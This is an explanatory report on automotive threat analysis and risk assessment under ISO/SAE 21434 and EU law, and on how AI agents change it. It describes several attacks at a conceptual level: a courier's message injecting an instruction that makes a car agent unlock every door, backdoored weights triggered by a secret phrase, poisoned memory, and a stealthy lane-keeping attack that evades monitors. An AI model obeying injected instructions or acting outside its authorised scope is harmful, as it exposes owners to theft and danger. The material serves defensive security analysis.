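# Threat analysis and risk assessment for systems that include AI components

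## What does a standard threat analysis and risk assessment do?

Threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA) is a procedure in which engineers list what an attacker could do to a product, rate how bad and how easy each attack would be, and decide what to do about it. Its best-known form comes from the car industry, in *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021), a standard written jointly by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and SAE International, an association of aerospace and vehicle engineers. Practitioners call the standard by its number, ISO/SAE 21434. The first edition, published in August 2021, is current until the planned second edition appears. Researchers have also applied the procedure to other kinds of product.

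Many products now contain an AI component, a part whose behaviour comes from a trained model rather than explicitly written rules. Some of these components are agents, which choose actions and carry them out through tools, such as a function that sends a message or unlocks a door. The vendor may ship the component with the product, or the user may install it later. Either way, the analyst has to consider new things to protect and new ways to attack the product, and the old ratings may no longer fit. These changes build on the standard procedure, which a car's door lock can illustrate.

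### From assets to attack paths

The procedure has seven activities, which *A Risk Assessment Framework Based on Fuzzy Logic for Automotive Systems* (Merola, Bernardeschi and Lami, 2024) lists in the standard's order. The analyst identifies the assets, identifies the threat scenarios, rates the impact, traces the attack paths, rates how feasible each path is, works out a risk value and decides how to treat the risk.

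The analyst first has to define what is being analyzed. ISO/SAE call this the item, a "component or set of components" that implements a function at the level of the whole vehicle. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (Abouelnaga and Jakobs, 2023) divides the item definition into the boundary, the functions, a preliminary architecture, and the security assumptions, such as that certain messages are encrypted. In the door-lock example, the item is the locking function, which consists of the key, the radio receiver, the control unit, the lock motors, and the stretch of the CAN bus between them. The CAN bus is the shared wiring over which a car's control units exchange messages.

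Next, the analyst identifies the assets. An asset is an "object that has value, or contributes to value", which in practice covers control units, sensors, software and the data that pass between them. Every asset has cybersecurity properties worth protecting, usually confidentiality, integrity and availability. The analyst works out what would happen to people if the asset lost one of these properties and records this as a damage scenario, an "adverse consequence" that involves the vehicle or one of its functions and affects a road user. Road users include passengers, pedestrians, cyclists, motorists and vehicle owners. In the example, the asset is the unlock message, the property is its integrity, and the damage scenario is a thief emptying the parked car.

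In threat scenario identification, the analyst looks for the "potential cause of compromise" of those properties. For the door lock, it is a forged unlock message that reaches the lock's control unit. Some teams find threat scenarios through discussion among experts. Others work through a checklist such as STRIDE, Microsoft's list of six threat types (spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service, elevation of privilege). Breier and Hou (2026) say in *Automotive Hardware Attacks* that a threat scenario should state which property of which asset is lost and leave the attacker's technique for later.

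The analyst rates the impact of each damage scenario in four categories (safety, financial, operational and privacy), rating each as negligible, moderate, major or severe. The safety level has to follow ISO 26262, the standard for functional safety in cars. A company may add categories if it can justify them. Breier and Hou stress that the rating depends on the consequence, not on how impressive the attack looks. A sophisticated laboratory technique used against a worthless asset still has low impact. For the theft from the parked car, an analyst might choose moderate financial impact and negligible safety impact.

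Attack path analysis identifies the ways an attacker could realise a threat scenario. An attack path is the "set of deliberate actions" involved, and the attacker is the "person, group, or organization" that carries them out. Analysts can work from the top down, branching from the threat scenario into the ways of reaching it (an attack tree), or from the bottom up, starting at known weaknesses. In one path for the door lock, the thief reaches the CAN bus through a part on the outside of the car, clips a small device onto the wires and sends the forged unlock message. The entry point is realistic: *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems and Its Implications for ISO/SAE 21434* (Ud din and Ahmed, 2026) cites documented car thefts with inexpensive devices of this sort.

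The definition of attacker assumes a human adversary, and the standard elsewhere refers to actors "with malicious intent". This wording fits poorly when a component can do damage without being attacked. Safety engineers use a separate procedure, hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA), which starts from malfunctions rather than malicious people. According to Merola and colleagues, engineers following ISO 26262 weigh how often a hazard occurs, how well the people involved can control it and how severe the harm would be, so the rating has no equivalent of an attacker's effort.

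### Rating how feasible an attack is

Each attack path gets an attack feasibility rating of very low, low, medium or high. The standard doesn't prescribe a rating method, but an annex contains three examples.

The attack-vector approach is the simplest and considers only how close the attacker has to get. A path over a network is rated high, one from an adjacent network is rated medium, one that needs local access is rated low, and one that needs physical access is rated very low.

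A somewhat finer approach borrows from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a public scheme for grading software flaws. The analyst multiplies four scores,

E = 8.22 × V × C × P × U,

where V stands for the attack vector, C for the complexity of the attack, P for the privileges the attacker needs beforehand and U for whether a user has to do something. Thresholds then turn E into a rating, and any value up to 1.05 counts as very low. A network path can reach 3.89. For a path that needs physical access V is only 0.20, so E never exceeds 0.91 and the rating is very low whatever the other three scores are.

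The attack-potential approach, which derives from the IT security evaluation standard ISO/IEC 18045, takes in more. The analyst adds up points for five kinds of effort. *Risk Assessment Graphs* (2023) and Breier and Hou both reproduce the standard's example values:

| Factor | Levels and points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | up to 1 day: 0; up to 1 week: 1; up to 1 month: 4; up to 6 months: 17; more than 6 months: 19 |
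| Specialist expertise | layman: 0; proficient: 3; expert: 6; multiple experts: 8 |
| Knowledge of the item | public: 0; restricted: 3; confidential: 7; strictly confidential: 11 |
| Window of opportunity | unlimited: 0; easy: 1; moderate: 4; difficult: 10 |
| Equipment | standard: 0; specialized: 4; bespoke: 7; multiple bespoke: 9 |

Elapsed time covers finding the weakness as well as developing and applying the attack. Knowledge of the item concerns how closely the manufacturer guards the information the attacker needs. The window of opportunity reflects what kind of access the attack requires and for how long. Bespoke equipment is equipment that somebody has to build specially. The sum of the five then falls into one of four bands:

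| Sum of points | Attack feasibility |
|---|---|
| 0–13 | High |
| 14–19 | Medium |
| 20–24 | Low |
| 25 or more | Very low |

The points measure how much an attack requires of the attacker, so a low sum means high feasibility. An attack that a layman could carry out within a few hours, using a laptop and public information, scores close to 0 and is rated highly feasible.

A feasibility rating can depend heavily on what the analyst assumes the attacker knows. In a simulated lane-keeping system, ud din and Ahmed fed the steering controller false position data, so that the car left its lane while its reported position looked normal. One version of the attack relied on the manufacturer's confidential design data. It scored 4 for time, 6 for expertise, 7 for knowledge, 4 for window of opportunity and 0 for equipment, a total of 21, which is low feasibility. The other version estimated the car's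 normal behaviour from recorded bus traffic and needed no inside information. It scored 1, 3, 0, 4 and 0 on the same factors, a total of 8, which is high feasibility and two bands above the first. The harm was the same, since both versions pushed the car about 1.25 metres from its intended path.

For the door lock, suppose the thief buys a ready-made device (0 points for time), needs some skill (3) but only public knowledge (0), has a moderate window of opportunity while the car is parked on the street (4), and uses specialized equipment (4). The total is 11, so the feasibility is high. An analyst who judged the window difficult would add six points, reach 17, and rate the feasibility of the same theft as medium.

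### From two ratings to a decision

In risk value determination the analyst combines impact and feasibility into a risk value from 1 (lowest) to 5 (highest). Several papers reproduce the example matrix from the standard's Table H.8, among them Merola and colleagues:

| Attack feasibility | Negligible impact | Moderate impact | Major impact | Severe impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
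| Medium | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Low | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Very low | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The door lock, with moderate impact and high feasibility, comes out at 3.

A company can also calculate the risk value with a formula. The standard's Table H.10 gives R = 1 + I × F, where R is the risk value and I and F are numbers representing the impact and feasibility levels. In their calculations, ud din and Ahmed use I = 2 for a severe impact and I = 0 for a negligible one, and F = 2 for high feasibility and F = 1 for low. An attack with a severe impact therefore gets 1 + 2 × 2 = 5 if its feasibility is high and 1 + 2 × 1 = 3 if its feasibility is low. Both values agree with the matrix. If the impact is negligible, the risk value is 1 at any feasibility level, because I × F is zero.

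Several attack paths often lead to the same threat scenario. In the standard's example, the scenario receives the highest feasibility among those paths, so blocking a difficult path does not lower the risk value while an easier one remains open. If one threat scenario leads to several damage scenarios, the analyst determines a separate risk value for each.

In the risk treatment decision, the company can avoid the risk by removing its source, reduce it with countermeasures, share it through a contract or an insurance policy, or retain it. When it shares a risk, or retains one based on an assumption, it records the reasoning as a cybersecurity claim, which somebody can check later against events. The carmaker in the example might reduce the risk by adding an authentication code to every unlock message. If a thief then needed an expert's skill (6) and confidential knowledge (7), the sum would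 rise from 11 to 21, feasibility would drop to low, and the risk value would drop to 2, which is the residual risk.

*Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis* (Marques, Villela and colleagues, 2026) describes in full the standard's worked example on headlamps. The asset is the message requesting that the lamps be on, and the property to protect is its integrity. In the damage scenario, the lamps go out unexpectedly during a night drive at medium speed, and the car collides head-on with a narrow fixed object, such as a tree. An attacker causes this by getting into the navigation unit over Bluetooth and making it send malicious signals that imitate a request to switch the lamps off. The gateway unit forwards these signals. The safety impact is severe and the attack feasibility is medium, so the risk value is 4. In a second scenario, an attacker blocks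 the information about approaching cars, and the automatic high beam stays in its low position. The operational impact is moderate and the feasibility is low, so the risk value is 2.

### How much the standard leaves to the analyst

Abouelnaga and Jakobs summarize the standard as "WHAT, not HOW". It names the levels but doesn't define them exactly, so companies take definitions from other sources. One source is EVITA, an earlier project on securing the networks inside vehicles. On its five-step scale for financial harm, a loss of about €10 is a 1, about €100 is a 2 and about €1,000 is a 3.

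Borrowing point values from another method can change an attack's rating. EVITA's point table resembles the one above, except that an attack of up to six months scores 10 instead of 17. An attack that needs only six months and a proficient attacker scores 20 under the standard's example values and rates low. With EVITA's figure it scores 13, which is high in the standard's bands.

Analysts also differ on how to rate an attack path with several steps that must all succeed. *Risk Assessment Graphs* adds the steps' points together, while EVITA gives the whole path the rating of its least feasible step. For two steps of 11 points each, addition gives 22 and a low feasibility rating, while EVITA's rule applied to the standard's bands leaves the path at high. Both approaches have merit. Two hard steps are harder than one, but an attacker who has bought equipment for the first step may not have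 to buy it again for the second.

The largest differences come from the choice among the three feasibility methods. Breier and Hou examined attacks in which an electromagnetic pulse disturbs a control unit while it checks a software update. The attack-vector and CVSS approaches both rate the feasibility as very low because the attack needs physical access. The attack-potential approach gives 27 points (very low) for the first person to work out the attack. For someone following published instructions, it gives 11 points (high) if they have their own unit to work on, 15 (medium) in a workshop with limited access, and 21 (low) if they have to get at a stranger's car. At major impact, these ratings produce risk values from 1 to 4 for the same control unit. Similarly, the door lock's risk value was 3 by attack potential, but either of the other two methods would lower it to 1 because the thief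 has to touch the wires. A value of 1 seems too low, since thieves do steal cars through the bus.

Breier and Hou work on hardware attacks and propose their own method, so they have a reason to emphasize cases where existing methods fail. But their arithmetic follows directly from the example values, and they cite a separate critique by Greiner and colleagues, who found that the attack-potential approach gives inconsistent results and that analysts interpret the window of opportunity very differently. Marques and colleagues found a milder inconsistency when they rated the headlamp attack with severity and skill levels from a public catalogue of attack patterns. They got a 3 where the standard's example has a 4.

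The standard calculation does not consider whether an attack would be detected. In ud din and Ahmed's simulation, the lane-keeping attack that needed no inside information got a risk value of 5, and so did four cruder attacks. None of the seven monitors they tested flagged more than 2.4 per cent of the samples during the first attack, but at least one flagged about two thirds or more during each of the cruder ones. They go beyond the standard and propose multiplying I × F by the share of attacked samples that the best monitor misses. This leaves the stealthy attack near 5 and lowers the others to between 1 and 2.4.

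The risk value is therefore a reasonable way to rank attacks within one analysis, by one team using one set of scales. I would not use it to compare two products from different companies.

### Why the procedure matters in law

On its catalogue page for ISO/SAE 21434, *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021), ISO describes the standard as not legally mandatory but increasingly a de facto requirement. The legal force comes from *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), in which the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) sets rules on type approval, the official permission a vehicle model needs before it goes on sale.

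Under the regulation, a manufacturer must identify the critical elements of the vehicle type, perform an "exhaustive risk assessment" and treat the risks it finds. The authority must refuse approval if the manufacturer has not done this or has ignored any threat listed in Annex 5. It must also refuse if the manufacturer provides a dedicated environment for aftermarket software on the vehicle without taking proportionate measures to secure it. The authority also tests a vehicle of the type, or has one tested, focusing on the risks that the assessment rated high.

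The assessment has to consider how the vehicle interacts with external systems. ISO/SAE 21434 is narrower, since it leaves systems outside the vehicle, such as back-end servers, out of scope but allows the analyst to consider them. The manufacturer also has to keep the assessment current after approval. It needs a certified cybersecurity management system with processes for doing this that continue after production ends, and the certificate lasts at most three years.

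UN R155 does not require the TARA of ISO/SAE 21434, but *UN R155 compliance*, a guide from the security vendor VicOne, describes the standard as widely used to meet the regulation. According to VicOne, the regulation applies to all new vehicles in the European Union from 7 July 2024 and to new vehicle types in Great Britain from 1 June 2026. Only vehicle manufacturers can obtain the approval, as the British Vehicle Certification Agency explains in *Cyber Security and Software Updating*. A supplier whose component could introduce a risk therefore meets the regulation indirectly, through the security requirements that the manufacturer passes down to it.

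## What changes when a vendor or a user adds an AI component?

Adding an AI component first changes the item definition, and every later step of the analysis depends on that definition. How much changes depends on what the component can do in the product and on who added it. A carmaker that adds a voice assistant through an update can revise its analysis before release. If an owner connects an agent to the car's account two years after buying the car, nobody revises the analysis, and the carmaker may never learn of the change.

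### Three kinds of component

A perception model turns sensor data into a classification. Suppose the car in the door-lock example gets a camera in the door pillar and a model that compares the face in view with the owner's. The model outputs a match score, and ordinary code unlocks the door if the score passes a threshold.

An assistant that only advises takes questions and returns text or speech. It can explain how to switch off automatic locking, but a person has to do it.

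An agent can act through its tools. If the car's owner asks it to let a courier leave a parcel in the boot, it calls the unlock function itself. It might also message the courier and lock the car afterwards.

Each kind of component changes the item definition differently:

| Part of the item definition | Perception model | Assistant that only advises | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functions | A sensor reading decides something that a key or a person used to decide | Answering, explaining, recommending | Any sequence of actions that the tools allow |
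| Interfaces | A sensor, and the code that uses the classification | A microphone or text box, documents to look things up in, often a link to a server | The assistant's interfaces, plus every tool |
| Data flows | Sensor data in, a label or score out | Questions and looked-up text in, free text out to a person | Questions, looked-up text and tool results in, commands out to other units |
| Permissions | None of its own | Read access to whatever it can look up | Read and write access, often through the user's own account |
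| Assumptions | The scene resembles the training data, and nobody has prepared it to deceive the model | The user can recognise bad advice | Each action is one the user wanted |

The perception model is the easiest of these to analyze because explicitly written code limits what its output can cause. For each possible label, the analyst can check what the car does if that label is wrong. The empty permissions row can be misleading, though. The face-matching model has no access to the lock, but a false match still opens the door because the surrounding code acts on the score. The item definition should therefore record what the surrounding code does with each output.

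If an assistant only advises, its bad output causes physical damage only when a person acts on it. This reduces the risk if the person can judge the advice, but a driver who asks whether it is safe to keep driving with a red warning light on usually asks because they can't judge that themselves. Read access also creates a risk, even if the assistant has no tool for acting on the car. An assistant that can look up past journeys might disclose them to a passenger, which is a loss of confidentiality.

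Adding an agent makes the authentication code on a door lock's unlock message less effective, even though the lock and its software haven't changed. The code protects against forged messages, but the agent can get the door unlocked without forging one. It asks an authorised control unit to unlock the door, and the unit attaches a valid code. The code proves which unit sent the message but not that the owner wanted the door open, so it now protects against less than the analyst thought.

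Agents also don't fit well into a procedure that analyzes one function at a time. ISO/SAE describe cybersecurity engineering for a single item, such as braking, and leave open how a carmaker divides functions among items. An agent that can unlock doors, read the calendar and send messages connects functions that different teams may have analyzed separately. A calendar entry that was harmless when the calendar was analyzed alone can now influence whether the agent unlocks a door.

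Putting all these functions into one item would soon make the analysis unmanageable. It seems more practical to define the agent as a separate item, list its tools as interfaces, and re-examine the assumptions in the analysis of every item that a tool reaches. The standard's definition of an item is broad enough to allow this.

The classification describes the component's role in a product, so an analyst can't determine it from the model alone. The same language model can be an adviser in one car and an agent in another, and adding a single tool turns an adviser into an agent. Marketing names don't help either, because vendors call both kinds "assistants". An analyst should classify the component by its list of tools and permissions.

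### When the vendor adds the component

In November 2025, Google began replacing Google Assistant with Gemini, an assistant built on its large language models, in Android Auto, the software that shows a phone's apps on a car's screen. Drivers can ask Gemini in ordinary speech to send a message or plan a route, so it is an agent in the sense used here, although its tools are limited. Google knew the design of both assistants, chose the tools and controlled the release date. A vendor in that position can redo the threat analysis before release and, if the risks are too high, remove a tool or postpone the update.

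The carmaker ships nothing new for the same update, because Android Auto runs on the phone and uses the car's screen, microphone and speakers. But any item definition that describes the voice button as a way to give a few fixed commands is now out of date. Whether a change follows the vendor route therefore depends on whose product the analyst is assessing.

A vendor that does ship the component can start by comparing the old item definition with the new one. SCHUTZWERK's *The new CRA guidance in practice* (2026), a guide from a security consultancy, recommends doing this before each release. The reviewer asks which interfaces, data flows, privileges, execution environments or dependencies have changed, and what new kinds of abuse follow. When a language-model assistant replaces a command-based one, the dashboard interface may be identical. Most of the difference is in the data flows and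 privileges, so a reviewer who looks only at the hardware and the screens will miss it.

### When the owner adds the component

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that the programmer Peter Steinberger first released in late 2025 under another name. Users install it on their own computer, connect it to a language model and give it instructions through a messaging app such as WhatsApp or Telegram. It can read and write files, run commands and operate a web browser. Users can add extensions, some of which have turned out to be malicious.

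An agent like this needs no special connection to a car, because many carmakers offer a phone app or website through which the owner can unlock the doors. If an owner gives the agent the login details so that it can warm up the car before work, the agent can also unlock the car, because the account allows both. In its analysis, the carmaker assumed that a person would press the unlock button. Now software can press it, and that software also reads the owner's messages, including messages from strangers. An attacker who can influence the agent through one of those messages no longer needs access to the CAN bus to unlock the car.

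An owner can make such a change in several ways, and each alters a different part of the item definition. Installing an agent on the car's screen adds a component. Connecting an outside agent to the car's account adds a data flow and an interface but leaves the car itself unchanged. Giving an already connected agent wider access changes only the permissions. This last change might take one tap on a phone, and it may matter most, for instance if it lets an agent that could read the battery level also open the doors.

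After any of these changes, the maker's analysis no longer matches the system. The maker doesn't know which agent the owner chose, which model it uses or what else it can access, so it can't simply repeat the analysis. The carmaker's server may not be able to distinguish the agent's request to unlock the door from one sent by the owner.

The maker can still analyze its own side of the connection in advance. It can assume that an agent of unknown quality will hold the owner's login, then work out the worst that agent could do through the available functions. The standard offers a precedent: a supplier can develop a component "out-of-context", without a particular item in mind, based on assumed security requirements. Here the maker would make assumptions about someone else's component. The analysis shows which functions are too dangerous to put behind an ordinary login, though it can't predict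 how a given agent will behave.

### A boundary that runs through the agent

Large language models usually run on a server because they need more computing power than a car carries. Typically, the car sends the driver's request to the server, the model chooses an action, and the server returns a command for the car to carry out. ISO/SAE 21434 covers aftermarket and service parts but not back-end servers. If the analyst uses the same boundary, the analysis includes the agent's tools but leaves out the model that chooses among them.

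If the server runs an agent, the assumption that its operator has secured it is a weak reason to trust its commands. Encryption and authentication protect a command on its way to the car, but they don't show why the model issued it.

It is safer to treat each command as possibly wrong and to analyze the unit in the car that receives it. The analyst can ask which commands the unit accepts, whether it accepts them while the car is moving, and when it prompts the driver to confirm. This analysis is within the standard's scope, but it doesn't cover assets on the server, such as voice recordings and stored journeys. To cover those, the analyst has to consider external systems, which the standard permits, and needs information from whoever runs the server.

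The standard provides for a cybersecurity interface agreement, in which a customer and a supplier settle who is responsible for which security work. A carmaker can negotiate one when it commissions its own model, but may have to accept the provider's usual terms when it rents a general-purpose model. The provider can also replace a rented model with a newer version overnight, and the assistant may then respond differently to the same request even though every software version number in the vehicle is unchanged.

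A carmaker that stops at the standard's boundary could still fall short of UN R155, which also covers interactions with external systems.

The second edition of ISO/SAE 21434 will probably keep this boundary. Krzeszewski (2025), who co-convenes the joint working group and leads its work on threat analysis, presented the plan on 9 December 2025 in *Roadmap and development status 2nd edition of ISO-SAE 21434*. The group collected industry comments in 2024 and settled the main questions in November 2025. It decided to keep the standard's scope and structure and to leave out external systems. The new edition is meant to clarify how the vehicle depends on those systems and refer readers to the standards that apply to them.

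Krzeszewski expected work to start in 2026 and take three years or more, so the edition would appear in 2029 at the earliest. Other joint projects had already delayed the start. None of the major themes he listed concerns AI, but some would help with AI components. The group plans guidance on carrying out the analysis from a supplier's viewpoint and with only partial information, which is all a carmaker has when it builds on somebody else's model. It also wants to introduce the concept of a "generic component", and it plans to publish at least two worked examples so that companies don't treat a single one as a blueprint.

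### Who has to assess what under EU law

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) requires manufacturers to secure "products with digital elements", meaning hardware or software that can connect to a device or network. The Act does not apply to motor vehicles because other EU legislation already covers them, according to the legal commentary website Mondaq. An assistant that a carmaker builds into a type-approved car therefore falls under UN R155.

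The Act matters for much of what an owner might connect to the car, and for similar products outside it, such as smart door locks. The European Union names these locks among the products that need a stricter conformity assessment, the check a manufacturer must complete before selling a product.

Since 11 September 2026, the Act has required manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents, with an early warning due within 24 hours. The remaining main obligations, including the risk assessment, apply from 11 December 2027. The European Commission published non-binding guidance on the Act on 27 July 2026, after a draft in March. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

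#### Models on servers

The Act draws the system boundary differently from ISO/SAE 21434. Under the final guidance, as SCHUTZWERK reports it, processing counts as part of the product if it takes place at a distance, the product could not perform one of its functions without it, and the manufacturer developed the software or is responsible for its development. The function doesn't have to be a core one. A manual alternative doesn't automatically remove the remote software from the analysis, so the maker of a smart lock can't exclude its voice agent just because the lock also has a keypad.

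Under these conditions, some of an agent's server-side components can be part of the product while others are not. The lock maker's own software, which assembles the context for the model and passes the model's commands to the lock, would be part of the product even if it ran on rented servers. A general-purpose model from another company probably would not, because the lock maker neither developed nor commissioned it. SCHUTZWERK similarly treats a third party's storage service as a dependency that the manufacturer still has to assess in proportion to the risk. The model would then remain in the risk assessment as a dependency, but its provider would not become a manufacturer of the lock.

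The Act may not cover a chatbot that people only use online. Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act Guidance Now Out* quotes the Commission's position that software that runs remotely and that the user only accesses is not, for that reason alone, a product under the Act. If an owner connects such a chatbot to the lock, the chatbot's provider may have no duty under the Act to assess what it could do with the lock.

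#### Acceptable risk and foreseeable use

The Act leaves a company less room to retain a risk than ISO/SAE 21434 does. According to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of the final guidance, the manufacturer has to judge whether a risk is acceptable by a regulatory threshold, not by its own risk tolerance, commercial strategy or costs. If the available measures can't reduce a risk enough, the manufacturer may have to change the product's design, functions or intended purpose. For a smart lock with an agent, that could mean removing the unlock tool so the agent can only lock the door.

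The assessment has to cover reasonably foreseeable use as well as intended use. DLA Piper's *Cyber Resilience Act*, which discusses the March draft, adds foreseeable misuse and the handling of third-party components. The requirement to cover foreseeable use is the strongest legal basis for including AI components that users add in the maker's analysis. A lock maker that offers a public interface for other software can reasonably be expected to foresee that some owners will connect an agent. But the maker can't foresee every agent or every permission an owner might grant, so the duty must have a limit, which the Act doesn't specify exactly.

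A warning in the manual is unlikely to be enough. In SCHUTZWERK's example, a manufacturer tells customers to operate a product only in trusted networks, but the control interface still needs authentication. By the same reasoning, telling owners not to connect agents would not make up for a login that gives every connected program full control of the lock.

#### When an update counts as a substantial modification

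A manufacturer that adds an AI component after sale must determine whether the update is a "substantial modification". An update is substantial if it affects the product's compliance with the essential cybersecurity requirements or changes the intended purpose for which the manufacturer assessed the product. If so, the manufacturer must treat the updated product as new and carry out a new conformity assessment, but it need not repeat tests on aspects the update does not affect.

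The European Commission's draft *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026) gives examples that closely match the step from adviser to agent. In one, a dashboard shows data from machines and raises alerts, and a new version can also adjust the machines' settings and restart them after a fault. The Commission regards this as a substantial modification because a monitoring tool has become a control tool. In another, an application that sorts and displays a user's emails and documents begins to build behavioural profiles and to decide by itself which content to promote or suppress. The Commission also regards this as a substantial modification.

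A manufacturer can avoid that result by planning ahead. The Commission describes a production monitoring system sold with its automated control features switched off. Because the original risk assessment covers their later activation, along with safeguards such as an operator override, switching them on is not a substantial modification. A lock maker that expects to add an agent could likewise assess the agent's tools before the first sale. This works only if the assessment describes the later component accurately, which is difficult when the model may not exist yet.

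In the Commission's view, even a change as small as adding a "remember me" login can be a substantial modification if it introduces a risk of stolen login tokens that the manufacturer never assessed. In a recital on feature updates, the European Union (2024) explains that new features typically broaden the attack surface, and gives the example of a new input element that requires the manufacturer to check what users enter. An AI assistant's text box is a new input element, and what users enter there is difficult to check because the manufacturer wants the box to accept almost any sentence.

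The manufacturer has to keep its risk assessment up to date even if an update falls below the threshold. The threshold matters particularly for older products, because most of the Act does not apply to a lock that went on sale before 11 December 2027 unless somebody substantially modifies it after that date. Adding an agent in 2028 could therefore bring an old lock under the Act, though according to Orrick, the manufacturer would not have to make the entire product comply.

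#### When nobody has to redo the assessment

The rules are weakest when an owner makes the change. Under Article 22 of the Act, as the Commission describes it, a person who substantially modifies a product becomes its manufacturer if they also make it available on the market. An installer who adds agents to smart locks and resells them would meet this test, but an owner who connects an agent to their own lock and keeps using it would not. The owner has no duty to assess the combination, and the lock maker must assess only what it could reasonably foresee.

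A company that sells an installable agent in the EU is the manufacturer of a software product and has to assess it. The manufacturer's duties generally don't apply to open-source software that nobody monetises, although an organisation that supports such software for commercial use may have the lighter duties of an "open-source software steward". An individual who publishes a free agent can fall outside the Act altogether, as Orrick explains for developers who offer free versions. An owner can therefore lawfully combine a lock and an agent without anyone having to assess the two together.

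#### The link to the AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act also requires AI systems that the Act classifies as high-risk to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including measures against attacks on training data and against inputs designed to make the model fail. To avoid duplicate work, Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act provides that a high-risk system within its scope meets the cybersecurity part of Article 15 if it fulfils the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements and the manufacturer's declaration of conformity demonstrates the required level of protection. Accuracy and robustness remain separate duties, which matters because AI components can do damage through error as well as through attack.

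Many assistants will not be high-risk systems, so Article 15 of the AI Act will not apply to them. For vehicles, the Act leaves most of its high-risk requirements to the type-approval rules, and legislators have to take these requirements into account when they adopt new measures under those rules.

EU legislators have postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules to late 2027 or 2028, according to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026). The Commission's AI Office, which implements the Act, is preparing guidelines on what counts as a substantial modification under it and how responsibility is divided among the companies that supply and use an AI system. According to Orrick, the Commission may also publish guidance on how the two Acts fit together. Until it does, a manufacturer whose product falls under both has to work out for itself whether an update that is substantial under one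 Act is also substantial under the other.

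## How does an analyst find the new assets and threats?

Once the item definition includes the AI component, the analyst lists the assets that came with it. The agent that can unlock the car brings at least eight:

| Asset | Properties that matter most | Example of a loss |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, the numbers a model learns in training | Integrity, confidentiality | Somebody substitutes an altered model that opens the boot on a secret phrase |
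| Training data | Integrity before training, confidentiality afterwards | The model repeats an address from another owner's journeys |
| System instructions, the vendor's standing text on how the model should behave | Integrity | The rule "ask before unlocking" disappears |
| Context | Integrity, confidentiality | The model takes a stranger's message for the owner's request |
| Stored memory | Integrity, confidentiality | A false entry says that the courier may always open the car |
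| Tool permissions | Integrity | An agent that could only lock the doors can now unlock them |
| Credentials, such as the login to the car account | Confidentiality | A thief copies the login and no longer needs the agent |
| The user's trust in the output | None of the three fits well | The owner believes a false report that the car is locked |

Availability is not in the table because the owner can still open this car with a key. If the face-matching camera were the only way to get in, availability would matter, because a crashed model would lock the owner out.

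Model theft fits the automotive procedure badly, because a damage scenario has to affect a road user and a competitor who copies the weights harms only the carmaker. The theft still belongs in the analysis, because a thief with a private copy can test attacks on it without access to a car. Training data can also leak, even though it isn't shipped with the product. *Threat Modeling for AI* (Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid, 2025) explains that a model memorises part of its training data, and an attacker can infer some of it by studying the model's behaviour.

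The user's trust is the hardest asset to handle because engineers can protect only the evidence it rests on. In the car, the message "doors locked" therefore has to come from the lock's own sensor, not from the model's account of what it did. Trust also affects how well a confirmation prompt works, since an owner who has tapped "yes" two hundred times will probably tap it again without reading.

### Are three properties enough?

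Suppose the owner has asked the agent to let a courier open the boot, but the courier's message also includes an instruction to unlock all the doors, and the agent follows it. The message arrived unaltered, the login stayed secret, the control unit attached a valid code and the lock worked. An analyst who checks these assets one at a time could find no loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability, even though a thief can now empty the car.

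An analyst can keep the three properties by looking at the context as a whole. It should have held only the owner's instructions and now holds a stranger's, so it has lost its integrity. Sanchez Vicarte and his co-authors at Intel make this easier to see by dividing the properties into nine capabilities that an attacker might gain. Four are ways of reading an asset: reading all of it, reading part of it, inferring its content, or observing only that somebody uses it. Four are ways of writing to it: changing anything, making limited changes, influencing it indirectly, or contributing data without being able to read the rest. The ninth is withholding the asset.

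The courier has the ability to contribute. He can add to the text the model acts on, but he can't read or alter the owner's request. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues regard this capability as unusually common and damaging in AI, and conventional analyses rarely list it separately.

The nine capabilities don't cover the agent's own mistakes. If the agent misunderstands "let him in" and opens the whole car, no outsider has read, written or withheld anything. A property requiring every action of the agent to stay within what the owner has authorised would cover this error as well as the courier's trick. ISO/SAE 21434 allows the analyst to add such a property, because it treats confidentiality, integrity and availability as the usual properties but not the only ones. The analyst can then write the threat scenario in the normal form, as a named property lost by a named asset: "the unlock tool acts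 outside its authorised scope".

The extra property is useful only if someone writes down a scope that an engineer can test, such as "boot only, while parked, for this courier, until six o'clock" rather than "in the owner's interest". A perception model with a fixed set of outputs doesn't need the extra property, because the integrity of its score already covers what can go wrong.

The draft European standard prEN 18282, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence*, does not settle the matter either. It defines cybersecurity for AI systems broadly, as resilience against malicious attempts to alter a system's "use, behaviour, performance" or to compromise its security properties. But its definition of an incident mentions only confidentiality, integrity and availability, and it defines integrity as "accuracy and completeness". The courier's message was accurate and complete, so his trick counts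 as an incident only if the analyst applies "integrity" to the agent's behaviour as well as to its data.

### Working upwards from the assets

In the Intel method, the analyst starts from the assets, whereas many guides to AI security have the analyst start from a known attack and check whether it would work on the product. The method lists eight types of asset: inputs, outputs, details about outputs such as confidence scores, datasets, model parameters, hyperparameters (the settings for a model's design and training), the criteria for validating or monitoring a model, and the results of that validation or monitoring.

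The analyst goes through the vulnerabilities the team knows about and notes which capability each would give an attacker over which asset. For parts from another company, the analyst writes down assumptions in the same form and justifies them. For example, a widely used model that many researchers have examined might deserve more trust than one uploaded from an anonymous account. A separate knowledge base lists each known attack as the minimum set of capabilities it needs. An attack is in scope if the attacker could obtain every capability in its set.

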